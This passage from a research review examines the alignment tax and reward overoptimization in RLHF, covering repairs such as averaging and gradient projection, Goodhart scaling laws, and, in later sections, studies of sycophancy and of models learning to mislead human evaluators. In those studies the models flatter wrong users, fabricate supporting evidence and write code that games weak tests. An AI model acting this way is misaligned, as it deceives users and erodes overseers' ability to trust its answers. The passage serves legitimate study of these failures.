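Averaging removed the entire gain from DPO for both Qwen models. There was little benchmark loss for it to reverse, because DPO had not lowered the average benchmark score of any of the three models. Averaging changed those scores by +0.2, −0.2 and −1.2 points.

Lu and colleagues argued that a single merger at the end can only trade one finished model's strengths against another's. They proposed merging at every training step instead:

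$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{F}(\Delta\theta_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{F}(\tau)$$

Here Δθ_t is the update that ordinary training would make at step t, and τ is the total change that supervised fine-tuning made to the pretrained weights. The function 𝓕 randomly sets some of the numbers to zero. Each step therefore also moves the weights very slightly in the direction of the earlier fine-tuning. In a test on the smallest model, the best value of α was about 0.0000005.

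Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised the three models' benchmark averages by 0.5, 1.1 and 1.3 points, and their AlpacaEval scores by 0.05, 0.28 and 1.57. But the trade-off remained. On the smallest model, the setting with the best benchmark average (41.8) scored 4.66 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations. The setting with the best MT-Bench score (4.85) had a benchmark average of 39.2.

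Lu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they strengthened the KL penalty, which raised benchmark scores and lowered preference scores. But making the penalty extremely weak didn't improve preference scores. At one hundredth of the value where the two optimizers performed similarly, ordinary DPO left the 7-billion-weight Qwen model with a lower MT-Bench score than before training. Some penalty can therefore help both abilities and preference scores, even if strengthening it further eventually creates a trade-off between them.

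### Removing the part of an update that conflicts

Merging pulls the whole model back, including changes that did no damage. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, instead tried to remove only the harmful part of each update. They calculated gradients on small samples of data about helpfulness and truthfulness, then subtracted from the safety gradient whatever lay along those directions:

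$$\tilde g = g - U(U^{\top}g)$$

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradients of the protected losses. Subtracting the safety gradient's projection onto these columns leaves the direction that improves safety fastest without changing the protected losses, as long as the step is small. The sine formula described the same kind of step for protecting translation.

In the two-weight network from the previous section, this method halves the damage to the old task without reducing final performance on the new one. It can't prevent all the damage because the old answer is exactly right at the start, so the gradient of its error is zero and the projection subtracts nothing. The first step therefore raises both weights to 1.25. From then on, the old task's gradient lies along u, so the projection leaves u unchanged and training raises only v, to 1.75. The new answer reaches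 3, as it should, and the old one ends at 1.25 instead of the 1.5 it reaches without the projection.

Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 safety examples. The table shows Llama's scores after DPO, and higher is better in every column. StrongReject tests whether a model resists harmful requests, and IFEval tests whether it follows exact instructions. MMLU tests general knowledge, and AdvGLUE tests understanding of deliberately altered text.

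| Version | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.59 | 67.28 | 71.07 | 46.30 |
| DPO | 97.66 | 41.22 | 66.21 | 33.17 |
| DPO, then averaging | 73.22 | 63.36 | 70.36 | 45.40 |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.35 | 58.99 | 69.64 | 43.05 |
| DPO with general data mixed in | 57.28 | 64.51 | 71.36 | 50.30 |
| DPO with projection | 85.89 | 63.77 | 71.57 | 49.59 |

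Plain DPO lowered Llama's IFEval score by 26 points. The same recipe lowered Qwen's by about one point and barely changed its MMLU score. The harmlessness training by Kim and colleagues also hurt Llama more than Qwen. In current open models of this size, preference training can do almost no harm or severely damage a particular skill, depending on the model and the recipe.

Every remedy recovered at least two thirds of Llama's IFEval loss, but they differed widely in how much of the safety gain on StrongReject they kept. Mixing in general data recovered 89 percent of the loss but kept almost none of the gain. Averaging recovered 85 percent and kept 40 percent, projection recovered 87 percent and kept 71 percent, and LoRA recovered 68 percent and kept 75 percent.

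The general data here were 10,000 comparisons of responses to ordinary requests, not the pretraining text that InstructGPT replayed. The mixture's failure is therefore weak evidence about InstructGPT's replay, which barely changed what labelers preferred.

Sun and colleagues also report an overall improvement that is less convincing than the table. When Llama had supervised safety training followed by DPO, projection raised its "average gain" from 19.74 to 32.98 percent. This figure averages the percentage changes on ten tests, including SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions on which Llama originally scored 1.90 percent. Llama scored 0.28 percent on SimpleQA after ordinary training and 3.28 percent after training with projection. That difference accounts for more than the whole improvement in the average. On the other nine tests combined, projection did slightly worse than ordinary training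 by this measure.

The method also protects mainly what its designers choose to measure. When the team used only helpfulness data in an experiment on Qwen, the model's SimpleQA score stayed low, at 1.94 percent. With only truthfulness data, the score was 3.17 percent, close to the original 3.33, but instruction following got slightly worse. Lin and colleagues had similarly found that tuning an averaging method on reading comprehension did little to preserve common sense. These methods can help a developer preserve a known ability, but they give little assurance about abilities nobody thought to include.

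Sun and colleagues attribute only part of the alignment tax to conflicting gradients. The other possible causes they list include poorly specified objectives, badly calibrated refusals and the choice of data.

### Choosing which comparisons to train on

The last of these causes may be the easiest to fix. Kim and colleagues used three measurements to look for human comparisons that damage a model without teaching it much.

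The first is how strongly the starting model already favors one of the two responses, measured by the average log-probability per token. If it strongly favors the response people chose, it has little left to learn, but training still changes its weights. If it strongly favors the rejected response, training has to reverse that preference, which may take a large change in the weights.

The second is the difference in length between the two responses. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, so a pair with very unequal lengths can produce a large update that reflects length more than quality. The third is how much vocabulary the pair shares with general text that the model should still handle well. Kim and colleagues argue that shared vocabulary makes updates more likely to interfere with how the model handles that text.

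They sorted the comparisons by each measurement and trained separate models on the resulting groups. In the table, "loss" is the fall in the average benchmark score, and "gain" is the rise in the share of new comparisons on which the model gave the chosen response a higher probability. Both are in percentage points. Group 1 has the lowest predicted risk.

| Group | Existing preference: loss | gain | Length: loss | gain | Vocabulary: loss | gain |
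|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 | 1.43 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 0.73 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 | 0.84 | 2.61 |

When the team sorted the data by existing preference, groups 1 and 4 produced exactly the same gain, but group 4 lost ten times as much ability. Sorting by length also produced two groups with equal gains, but one lost more than three times as much ability as the other. Shared vocabulary predicted smaller gains but not larger losses, so the interference argument fits these results poorly.

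BALIGN, the selection method that Kim and colleagues built from the three measurements, discards the comparisons with the highest combined risk. They report that it preserved general abilities without reducing the alignment gain.

The groups with equal gains are among the clearest cases of a loss that brought no benefit, at least by this measure of gain. But the measure only tests whether a model ranks two existing responses correctly, so two models could tie on it and still earn different rewards for the responses they write. To rule that out, a separate reward model or human judges would have to score responses from both models.

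## Whether a successful repair counts against the proxy explanation

Replay, weight averaging and projection each recovered much of the benchmark performance lost in preference training, at least on some models. A defender of the forgetting explanation can argue that if developers can remove most of a loss by raising a mixing coefficient from 0 to 27.8, the loss looks like a flaw in the training recipe rather than a sign of a deep problem with optimizing proxies.

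*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* comes close to this view when it calls the tax "inherently a catastrophic forgetting issue." But this is a premise of the paper's experiments. The paper gives it as the reason for trying remedies from research on forgetting, before reporting how well they worked.

A defender of the proxy explanation can reply that the remedies work by fixing the proxy or by optimizing it less. Replay rewards the model for predicting French sentences, so the objective no longer leaves French out. Early stopping ends the optimization before the losses reach their full size, and averaging undoes part of the optimization. In the theory presented in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026), which treats abilities as directions in a network's internal activity, averaging shrinks the change that training made without altering its direction. An α of 0.2 would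 then keep a fifth of the gain and a fifth of the loss.

Nobody seems to have published either argument in full, but the reply fits the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose for their own model.

### Remedies in the budget model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep the condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually does unlimited harm. They also assume that utility and cost are smooth, and that each extra unit of an attribute is worth no more than the last and costs no less. They then change what the robot or the designer may do.

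One remedy is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting level. The designer sets the proxy equal to the full utility function with those attributes fixed:

$$\tilde U(s_J)=U\big(s_J,\,s_K^{(0)}\big)$$

Here s_J stands for the attributes in the proxy, and s_K^(0) for the starting levels of the omitted ones. Any gain in the proxy is now an equal gain in utility. This is difficult to achieve because the robot must avoid affecting what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes."

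The other remedy is to update the proxy over time. A person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can switch the robot off or give it a new proxy. This helps only under the efficiency assumption described earlier. Without it, the safest choice is to switch the robot off immediately, which gains nothing. The designer should fill the proxy with the attributes that have the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of budget:

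$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i=\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

For small enough changes, raising this proxy then also raises utility. The robot has to move slowly compared with how often the person checks, and must not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

In the website example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the starting state (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being each have one of about 0.07, so the designers were right to reward revenue and engagement at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities equal 0.1 and the guarantee no longer holds. Switching the optimizer off there gives a utility of 20, the highest possible, whereas leaving it on gives 14.1.

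Holding the omitted attributes fixed does much worse from the same starting point. Diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 budget units, so revenue and engagement can't rise.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. In each round, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. On the website, one round could trade well-being for revenue, giving (5, 1, 7, 5), and the next could trade diversity for engagement, giving (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that both remedies would be hard to implement.

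A successful repair doesn't show whether the proxy explanation or the forgetting explanation is right, because we would expect one under either. In the budget model, we would expect replay and projection to work because they resemble holding omitted attributes fixed, and stopping early to work because it resembles a person switching the robot off. We would also expect these methods to work if forgetting caused the regression, since replay restored the old answer in the two-weight network, where the tasks didn't conflict.

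### What the repair costs in reward

How much proxy gain a repair gives up is more informative than whether it succeeds. At the website's starting state, protecting the omitted attributes meant giving up all the possible gain in the proxy. It would have meant giving up much less from (1, 1, 5, 5), where the site had unused budget. An efficient optimizer gains nothing by reducing diversity or well-being until it has used up that budget.

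If a developer can restore translation performance while giving up almost no reward, then translation and reward were not competing strongly at that point in training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 assumes that the two draw on a shared, limited resource, so it would poorly explain the loss in translation performance. They don't discuss benchmark regressions, so this inference goes beyond their argument.

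Young's theory gives the price a formula. The tax rate τ is the squared cosine of the angle between the direction that improves safety and the direction that improves an ability. With several abilities, it measures how much of the safety direction lies within the space their directions span. The share of the possible safety gain that remains when training leaves every ability unchanged is

$$\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

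For one ability, this is the sine formula given earlier. Young says that when τ is 1, any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but this is true only if the directions are opposed. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so τ is 0.25 whether the cosine is −0.5, where safety training harms the ability, or 0.5, where it helps. A high rate alone therefore shows that the directions overlap, but not whether they conflict.

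Even a real conflict might not be fundamental. Young distinguishes overlap caused by the data and tasks from incidental overlap, which arises because a network packs many features into a limited number of dimensions. With 100 unrelated abilities, incidental overlap adds about 0.10 to τ in a network with 1,024 internal dimensions, but about 0.02 in one with 4,096. Young calls the tax an engineering problem if it shrinks as networks gain dimensions, and a fundamental trade-off that requires a different objective if it levels off.

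*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* reports that averaging only the first eight layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. If averaging merely scaled down both the reward gain and the benchmark loss, the reward would have fallen, so weaker optimization does not fully explain why averaging works.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested the price more directly. They used reinforcement learning to make Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B safer, with a safety classifier supplying the reward. They first recorded the inputs K that each weight matrix W receives when the model processes 1,000 samples of common sense, mathematics and code. They then restricted every update Δ so that ΔK is close to zero, which means that

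$$(W+\Delta)K\approx WK$$

and the matrix's output on those recorded inputs barely changes. The table shows the results for Llama, with DPO on safety labels for comparison. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give the percentage of harmful requests that succeed, so lower is better. The other columns measure general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following.

| Version | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
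|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 7.50 | 34.15 | 63.79 | 75.44 | 96.15 |
| DPO | 5.67 | 14.83 | 57.78 | 62.55 | 93.60 |
| Restricted updates | 0.18 | 16.81 | 63.64 | 76.42 | 93.23 |

DPO lowered the model's school mathematics score by 13 points. Restricted updates made the model about as safe as DPO did without lowering that score. Across seven ability tests and both models, the largest drop with restricted updates was 2.9 points, on AlpacaEval.

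The two methods differ in more than the restriction, so Niu and colleagues also ran their reinforcement learning algorithm without it. With no protection, the models became safe but lost a lot of general ability. A KL penalty prevented much of that loss, but also much of the gain in safety. Restricting the updates preserved both safety and general ability.

A single repair that sacrifices little safety or ability is enough to show that the two weren't in strong conflict. A repair that sacrifices a lot is weaker evidence that they were, because the method may just be clumsy. Someone who had tried only the KL penalty would have concluded that safety and ability were in sharp conflict.

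Young takes the small ability losses in this experiment as evidence that τ is small. The amount of safety the models gained despite the restriction is better evidence, because the restriction is designed to prevent ability losses whatever the angle between the directions.

The loss in benchmark performance also depends on which part of the network training changes. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) reports that training only selected attention heads, the components that carry information between words, gave a better trade-off between safety and utility than training the full model. When safety training changed a riskier set of heads in a Mistral model, its MMLU score was 27.78 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Projecting out conflicting gradients raised the score to 51.43 percent.

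A defender of the proxy explanation can still reasonably reply that protecting a few abilities may be possible with little loss of safety, while protecting all of them is not. When Niu and colleagues increased the general samples from 500 to 2,000, ability scores rose and safety fell. They attribute this to the smaller set of directions left for safety training.

The lost reward could add up as more abilities are protected. Suppose each ability's direction has a squared cosine of 0.001 with the reward direction, and the abilities' directions are perpendicular to one another. Protecting one ability would reduce the possible gain in reward by 0.05 percent, protecting 100 would reduce it by 5 percent, and protecting 500 would reduce it by 29 percent.

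A repair may also require giving up more as optimization gets stronger, as it does on the website once the budget runs out. A repair that gives up little is therefore evidence about what caused a particular loss at a particular level of reward, but much weaker evidence about what a stronger optimizer would do.

### Losses without a benchmark

OpenAI could repair the regressions in reading comprehension and translation because it had tests for those skills. The worry about proxies mostly concerns qualities that nobody measures, and a developer can't tune a coefficient to restore a quality without first noticing its loss.

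In a related argument, Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) calls the neglect of unevaluated qualities "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug," and says that developers who patch one flaw tend to find new gaming where they weren't looking. The paper's model adapts work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

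In the model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, and evaluators score only some of them. The agent acts as if each quality had this weight:

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if evaluators score it}\\(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if they do not}\end{cases}$$

Here w_i is how much the designer values the quality, r_i is its weight in the score, and λ is how far the score drives the agent's behavior. Suppose the designer values two qualities equally, each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and evaluators score only one. With w and r equal to 1 and λ equal to 0.5, the agent spends 80 percent of its effort on the scored quality and 20 percent on the other, although the designer would prefer an even split.

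This result concerns a shortfall from the ideal, whereas a regression is a drop from the model's performance before training. If training also makes the agent more capable, it could achieve more with 20 percent of its effort than it previously did with half. Wang and Huang's model also assumes a fixed budget, which they justify by noting that a language model has finite computation when it answers. As with response length, that argument applies to qualities of a single answer, not to abilities used in separate answers. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on a scored quality can also improve unscored ones, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

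Their argument is more troubling for agents that use many tools, because developers must check how the tools work together as well as how each one works. If every pair of tools interacts, developers have at least 55 qualities to check with 10 tools and at least 5,050 with 100. Five checks per tool could cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050.

Repairs that need examples of the abilities to protect have this problem too. Sun and colleagues' projection method uses a stand-in for general capability, which is a second proxy and can also leave out some abilities.

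Averaging avoids the problem because it needs no list of abilities. The best evidence that this matters comes from *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025), which studies the loss of calibration, something earlier work on averaging had not measured. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is always 90 percent confident but right 40 percent of the time has an error of 0.5.

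They averaged raw models with the finished assistants made from them, so their results reflect the effects of supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. The table shows results for Google's Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy and calibration error are for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A higher ToxiGen score means less toxic output.

| Assistant's share of the weights | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | IFEval (%) | ToxiGen |
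|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw model) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (assistant) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

Averaging reduced calibration error at every share, although the procedure does not use calibration. It probably also restores some qualities that nobody has measured.

The last column shows the danger of judging a repair's side effects from too few tests. Mixing in 10 percent of the raw model improved accuracy and calibration and lowered the instruction-following score by less than a point. But the ToxiGen score fell by 28 points, about two thirds of the way back to the raw model's. The score for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B also fell sharply, from 82.8 to 58.1. That is slightly below its raw model's 60.3, which is odd for a mixture that is nine tenths assistant, so the test may be measuring something besides lost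 safety training. Hu and colleagues warn developers to test any averaged model thoroughly for safety before using it.

Averaging can only bring back what the starting model had. If the starting model was never careful about some kind of harm, mixing it back in won't make the assistant careful. Averaging also can't restore a skill that the model first learned during reinforcement learning and lost later in the same run, unless the developer saved a copy in between.

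The limit is more serious when the damage is outside the model. The attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy omits are features of the world, such as the well-being of a website's community, whereas a benchmark regression is a change in model weights, which the developer can back up. Averaging a company's ranking model with last year's version won't undo the harm the ranking has already done to the community.

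## Qualities that fall because the reward favours their loss

Mixing pretraining text into RLHF restored most of InstructGPT's translation ability and barely changed how much labellers preferred its responses. Other qualities are harder to restore because responses without them score higher. Suppose a user writes that Einstein failed mathematics at school, and a model agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time. If agreeing earns a reward that is higher by β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, the optimal policy agrees 73 percent of the time, so the model becomes less truthful without losing any knowledge.

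A favoured loss is a fall in quality that happens because worse responses earn more reward. Decay is the accidental decline of an ability unrelated to the reward. Forgetting explains decay well, but it doesn't explain why a model would drift toward whatever the reward model overrates. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking whether worse responses score higher, or whether quality falls under optimization that leaves the weights unchanged.

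### A large model standing in for people

The founding experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Collecting human judgments is expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

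As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. These formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model. The coefficient α describes the early improvement, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both coefficients depend on the optimization method, and β shrinks as the proxy reward model gets larger.

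In best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which takes about 148 samples per prompt, and returns to its starting level at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

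Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model's weights, so forgetting can't explain a fall in gold score there. The proxy must be giving its highest scores to responses that the gold model rates poorly.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those on which the proxy was trained, because random error in the proxy isn't enough to cause it. If the error is independent of quality and both follow a normal distribution, each extra point of proxy score still brings some extra quality on average, or half a point if the error and quality have equal variance. They also compare the fall to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since a proxy that ignores relevant features could fail in the same way.

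A KL penalty didn't help much. It worked like early stopping, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

The experiment doesn't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want. If labelers reward answers that only look right, the gold model learns to reward them too, and the experiment treats those answers as good. Gao and colleagues also note that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Since the gold score is a single number, it doesn't show which qualities fell.

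### How far more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-weight gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights to study how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, where true rewards follow a normal distribution, the gain Δ in true reward can't exceed

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

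Here σ is the spread of true rewards among responses, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37 percent.

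In the experiments, the best gold score did grow about this slowly. A curve based on the square root of log M fitted the results for the smallest proxy with an R² of 0.992, although log M alone fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, so forgetting did not affect their results either.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that doing this in k rounds adds β_RL · d · log k to the final gold score. But Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can reinforce the errors the policy is already exploiting, because the policy produces the reward model's next training data. In their small-scale tests,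 this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Their remedy penalizes the policy for how its outputs would shift the reward model, and they report that it prevented the collapse in a pipeline using Llama-3.2-1B.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what kind of reward error a KL penalty can contain. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. The answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

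$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty \quad\text{for every } t>0$$

which means that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a familiar example.

If rewards under the starting model are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an average reward as high as you like while staying as close as you like to the starting model. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, so that rewards above 10,000 occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses raises its average reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.02. With normally distributed rewards and a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence allows a gain of at most 0.2. The other 999 responses are no better than before, so if the huge rewards are errors, the model has gained nothing of value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

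The result reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If V has no upper limit, loosening the penalty then makes the true value grow without limit.

The team examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion weights and one with 7 billion, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. The rewards looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text raised the reward from an average of 0.33 to only 2.24, and the text it found was extremely improbable. Using that text 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it doesn't rule out worse cases.

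These measurements don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, because light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't produce it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. If scores are exact for excellent responses but noisy for mediocre ones, the highest scores can go to mediocre responses with large errors, even though the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. The reward can therefore favour a loss of quality without the extreme rewards that would defeat a KL penalty completely.

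### Agreement with users who are wrong

Sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users when they are wrong, is the best-studied regression that the reward itself may favour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

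That account suggests that the reward favored the loss, but doesn't establish it. OpenAI called the account an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Controlled studies provide better evidence.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in the human comparisons. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a model that predicted people's choices from those features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But any one feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to choose truthful responses.

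The team also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a correction 95 percent of the time. This comparison favoured the sycophantic responses, because the corrections gave no explanation and the team had used a reward model to pick each sycophantic response from 4,096 attempts. The sycophantic response usually scored lower than a correction that explained the user's mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

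Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated more of their mistakes. But using the same reward model for best-of-n sampling from an earlier Claude reduced the repetition of mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute too.

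A newer experiment helps explain the mixed results. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

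They then applied best-of-n sampling to an ordinary fine-tuned model. Drawing more samples made the selected answers more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This matches their proof that optimization increases sycophancy when agreement and reward tend to go together among the starting model's responses. It is also direct evidence of a loss that the reward favours, because the worse answers scored higher and became more common without any change to the model's weights.

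The human data may be less to blame than these results suggest. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with users is often right, because users are often right. They graded responses in three sets of human comparisons, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

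| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In two of the datasets, people favored agreement more when the user's factual claim was valid than when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own prompts, shows the opposite. Even harmless data could cause trouble, though, because a model trained on many valid claims may learn that agreement in general earns reward, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note.

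The same study includes a training experiment in which only the reward differed between runs. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, using another language model as the judge. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. For each value, they did one run with grading instructions that emphasized it and another with instructions that favored its opposite. To emphasize social harmony, they told the judge to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

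After 1,000 steps, the emphasized versions agreed inappropriately on 39.9 percent of test prompts and the opposite versions on 36.9 percent. This gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The emphasized version was worse for all 20 values, and forgetting doesn't explain why the difference would always go the same way.

The effect is modest, however. A model trained with a neutral judge also agreed inappropriately 37.9 percent of the time, and a test of 20 randomly chosen values gave gaps in both directions. In a separate test of 14 finished models, putting a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without any training. OpenAI had also warned in its first post about the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects.

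### Answers that look right

Sycophantic answers please a user who already holds a mistaken view, but a model could also learn to persuade a careful evaluator who has no stake in the answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used programming problems and questions about long passages because both have known right answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program.

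For the reading questions, the team used two reward models, one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on human judgments of the same kind of task. The first and last columns below show changes in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Answers approved | Evaluators' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | +23.5 |
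| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | +24.1 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | +18.3 |

Approval rose in every case, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain its results. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance.

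The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read in the three minutes allowed, so the evaluators had to depend on the model's argument. People with more time might have caught many of the errors. But developers who collect ratings in bulk face similar time limits, especially when the work is long or technical.

The programming reward clearly favoured one of the failures. It gave full marks to any program that passed the two simplest tests for a problem, though a correct program had to pass all of them, about 34 on average. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. Training then produced partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

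The trained model's programs also became harder to read. This might be decay, because the reward depended only on the two tests, and an unreadable program scored no higher than a readable one that behaved the same way. Reinforcement learning may have damaged a habit of clear writing that the reward didn't protect. On the reading questions, the model learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. The reward models for those questions learned from human judgments, so they could plausibly give a wrong answer a higher score when the argument for it was convincing. Comparing their scores for honest and invented arguments for the same answer would show whether they rewarded invention.

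### Confidence and variety

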